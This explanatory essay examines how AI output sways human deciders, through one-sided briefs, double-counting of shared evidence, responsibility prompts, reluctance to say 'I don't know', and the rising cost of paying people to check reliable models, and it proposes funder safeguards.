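Suppose a proposal has ten strengths and ten weaknesses. Each strength multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 and each weakness divides them by 1.5, so someone who reads the whole proposal puts the odds at 1 to 1. The model's brief has room for only six points and lists four strengths and two weaknesses. A reviewer who takes these as representative will put the odds at 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69 per cent. Every point in the brief is true, so she would find no errors if she checked it against the proposal.

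The analysts in Anthropic's trial faced a similar problem, since most of the agent's influence came from choices made before its final recommendation. But no experiment seems to have tested how much a language model's choice of true facts sways deciders when it gives no verdict. A funder could test for this effect by having some reviewers score old proposals from the model's brief and others score the same proposals from the full file. If scores from the brief are consistently higher or lower, its selection of facts is probably one-sided.

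### A verdict based on evidence the decider already has

If the person deciding sees the model's verdict as well as the evidence, she may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a physician starts with even odds that a patient has a disease. A test result multiplies the odds by three, but what the patient tells her divides them by five. The odds are now 3 to 5, a probability of 38 per cent, and she decides not to treat. A model given only the test result then outputs odds of 3 to 1. This should not change her estimate, because she has already used the test result. But if she treats the model's estimate as an independent second opinion, she will multiply by three again, reach odds of 9 to 5, or 64 per cent, and treat the patient.

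Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. A team based mainly at MIT modelled its effects in Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, and extended the model in Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, which received press coverage that November. The newer model uses two main quantities. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Her trust, β, is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means that she takes it at face value. If she ignores the overlap completely, the AI can make her less accurate only when

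λ > 1 − β/2,

and then only if the AI has less than (β + 2λ − 2)/β times as much evidence as she does. With full trust and an overlap of 90 per cent, the AI needs at least 80 per cent as much evidence as she has before it helps. If she gives it half weight, it needs only 60 per cent. Some distrust therefore protects her from double-counting, although it also wastes more of what a strong AI could tell her.

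The loss of accuracy in this model is small. Someone who is right 76 per cent of the time alone would fall to about 75 per cent at worst, with full trust and an overlap of 90 per cent. The effect on her confidence can be much larger. If she is 80 per cent sure and a language model with exactly the same evidence agrees, double-counting that evidence will make her 94 per cent sure.

Zewe (2026) begins MIT's news article on the study, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, by saying that even the most capable assistant won't improve the accuracy of someone who doesn't realise it is repeating what she knows. In the study's model, this holds only if the assistant has nothing new to add. Otherwise, a capable enough assistant makes her more accurate even if she ignores the overlap between what it knows and what she knows.

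Kong and colleagues reanalysed 2,199 answers to multiple-choice questions from 315 online workers, who answered alone, saw an answer from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent. The data ruled out the possibility that workers treated the AI's evidence as fully independent of their own, but couldn't show how much of the overlap they noticed. Their clearest mistake was giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Workers paired with GPT-4o reached 85 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o alone reached 88.

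Little of the AI's evidence duplicated what the workers already had. Kong and colleagues estimate an overlap of 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama. The workers trusted the AI so little that double-counting could make them less accurate than they would be alone only if the overlap were above about 86 per cent.

An experiment with professional radiologists gives more direct evidence of double-counting. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists treated the AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent, and also gave the predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but seeing background information about the patient did. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually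 better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

A reviewer who works from a model's brief may have far more evidence in common with the model than the online workers did. If the brief contains everything the model relied on, λ is 1 and the same model's verdict adds no new evidence, though it might still help if the model weighs the evidence better than she does. If the brief leaves things out, the verdict may also reflect facts she hasn't seen. She should therefore give the verdict less weight when the brief is more complete.

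### A delayed verdict and a reminder of responsibility

If the reviewer scores before seeing the model's verdict, the funder gets a score that the verdict can't have influenced. Whether she then revises her score could depend on whom she thinks the funder will blame for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 licensed physicians. The physicians each diagnosed ten written cases and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise if the two diagnoses differed.

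The physicians were randomly assigned to four groups of 24. One group was told that physicians bore full responsibility, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. Physicians in the third group, under a "dynamic" rule, saw prompts about responsibility when they disagreed with the model. The control group had no rule.

| Rule | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
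|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 15 points |
| Full responsibility | 60% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 50% | 38 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 72% | 4 points |

The dynamic rule raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Accuracy fell under equal responsibility, which could be chance, but those physicians were significantly worse at judging their own accuracy.

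Why the dynamic rule worked is unclear. Physicians under the equal and dynamic rules revised their diagnoses about equally often, and both groups did so more than the control group. If the model was usually right, more revision should have helped both groups, yet the dynamic group finished 22 points ahead of the equal group. Perhaps the prompts helped physicians tell when to revise, but with only 24 people in each group, differences in skill may also have contributed.

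Liu and Wu define the confidence gap as the absolute difference between a physician's confidence and whether the diagnosis was right, but their figures make more sense as a comparison of average confidence with average accuracy. If they calculated the gap case by case, a gap of 4 points would mean that physicians had almost no confidence in nearly every diagnosis they got wrong, which is implausible.

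The physicians in the trial faced no real liability, so its results are better evidence about the wording and timing of a prompt than about how the law should assign blame. The system also went straight to the next case whenever the physician and the model agreed, so a mistake they shared would not have prompted a second look.

### A colleague who uses the model

A model can influence a funding decision even if the decider never sees its output. If one member of staff uses the model to investigate a proposal and then briefs the colleague who decides, the brief can pass on any influence the model had on the investigator.

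Let the model's score be *m* and the score the investigator would have given alone be *h*. If the investigator moves halfway to the model, the score in the brief is 0.5*m* + 0.5*h*. If the funder then averages that score with the model's, the result is

0.5*m* + 0.5(0.5*m* + 0.5*h*) = 0.75*m* + 0.25*h*.

The model has three-quarters of the weight instead of half, as with the grant reviewer who entered 61 after seeing a 70, and the extra averaging can make the result less accurate. If *m* and *h* have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 100, the investigator's blended score has an error variance of 50. Averaging that score with the model's raises the variance to 62.5, so the funder would do better to use the blended score as it is. Averaging again helps only if the variance of the investigator's unaided errors is more than about 1.7 times that of the model's errors.

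The model's influence is harder to see when its score isn't part of the final calculation. Suppose the investigator and the decider each move halfway to the same model's score, the decider because she privately asks a chatbot built on it. The model then has half the weight in the average of their two scores, but the funder's records show only two human opinions. If the decider instead reads the full proposal and forms her own view without a chatbot, the model's weight falls to a quarter. This is similar to giving a machine report to only one of two peer reviewers. But if she reads only the brief, her view still depends on what her colleague and the model included in it.

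The forensic case manager does a similar job, but mainly withholds information that the examiner doesn't need. An investigator who uses a model has to pass on the facts the model found but not its conclusions, and may not know which parts of their own opinion came from the model. The analysts in Anthropic's trial often repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

No experiment seems to have tested whether a human briefing makes the decider more independent of the model. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) comes closest. Its participants played students who chose courses with a human adviser, and in some conditions the adviser used an AI tool that caught invalid choices. But the participants knew about the tool, and the study examined their trust in the adviser.

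A funder could make the arrangement safer by having investigators record a score before they open the model's output, and by leaving all scores out of the brief. To test these safeguards, the funder could randomly vary the model's verdict on old proposals, as Anthropic's trial did, and check whether deciders who read only the brief still gave scores that followed the verdict.

### Rewards for accuracy

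People might resist a model's influence better if their mistakes cost them money. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

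In one experiment with 843 people, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". A reminder of these terms appeared with every question.

| | No AI | AI available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know", no reward | 32% | 2% |
| Said "I don't know", with reward | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no reward | 28% | 11% |
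| Answered correctly, with reward | 27% | 16% |

When AI was available, the reward made people ask it for fewer answers and get more questions right. It also made them somewhat more willing to say "I don't know", but it had a similar effect on people without AI, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 30 points or more. The gap was about as large in another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically. Under the payment rule, having AI available cost the rewarded participants about 5.5 cents a question.

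Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this wasn't sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Under this payment rule, an answer is worth giving if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and many people could reasonably expect that of an AI. The experiments show that an available answer can stop people from admitting that they don't know, but not how often this would happen with a model that is usually right. For a funder, the equivalent risk is that a reviewer accepts the model's verdict when they would otherwise have asked the applicant for more information.

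### Why checking costs more as models improve

The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to check a model becomes more expensive as its errors become rarer. Suppose checking a file takes effort that a reviewer values at $2, and she catches any error if she checks. Her employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the model is wrong once in ten files, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the model is wrong once in a hundred files, the bonus must be at least $200, and the employer will pay it on nearly every file.

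According to Knowledge at Wharton, an organisation in this position may limit its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. More complicated payment rules might slow that growth but can't stop it.

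The proof assumes that the employer can't take money from the reviewer. A $200 fine for each missed error would motivate her as strongly as the $200 bonus, and she would rarely have to pay it, though few people would accept a job on those terms. The proof also assumes that she cares only about pay and effort, but many reviewers want to do the job well.

Yin and colleagues propose instead that employers pay reviewers for catching planted errors. If the employer plants an error in 5 per cent of files and pays $40 for each one caught, a reviewer earns $2 on average for checking a file, however accurate the model is. The bonuses cost the employer about $2 a file instead of $200. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. A funder could use it to pay for careful budget checks, but not for an independent view of a proposal's merit.

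If the model's verdict is withheld, the reviewer has no answer to copy, but she could still skim the evidence or ask her own chatbot. If she sees the verdict after scoring, she could enter a careless first score and then switch to the model's, so the funder would need to judge her work by both her first and final scores.
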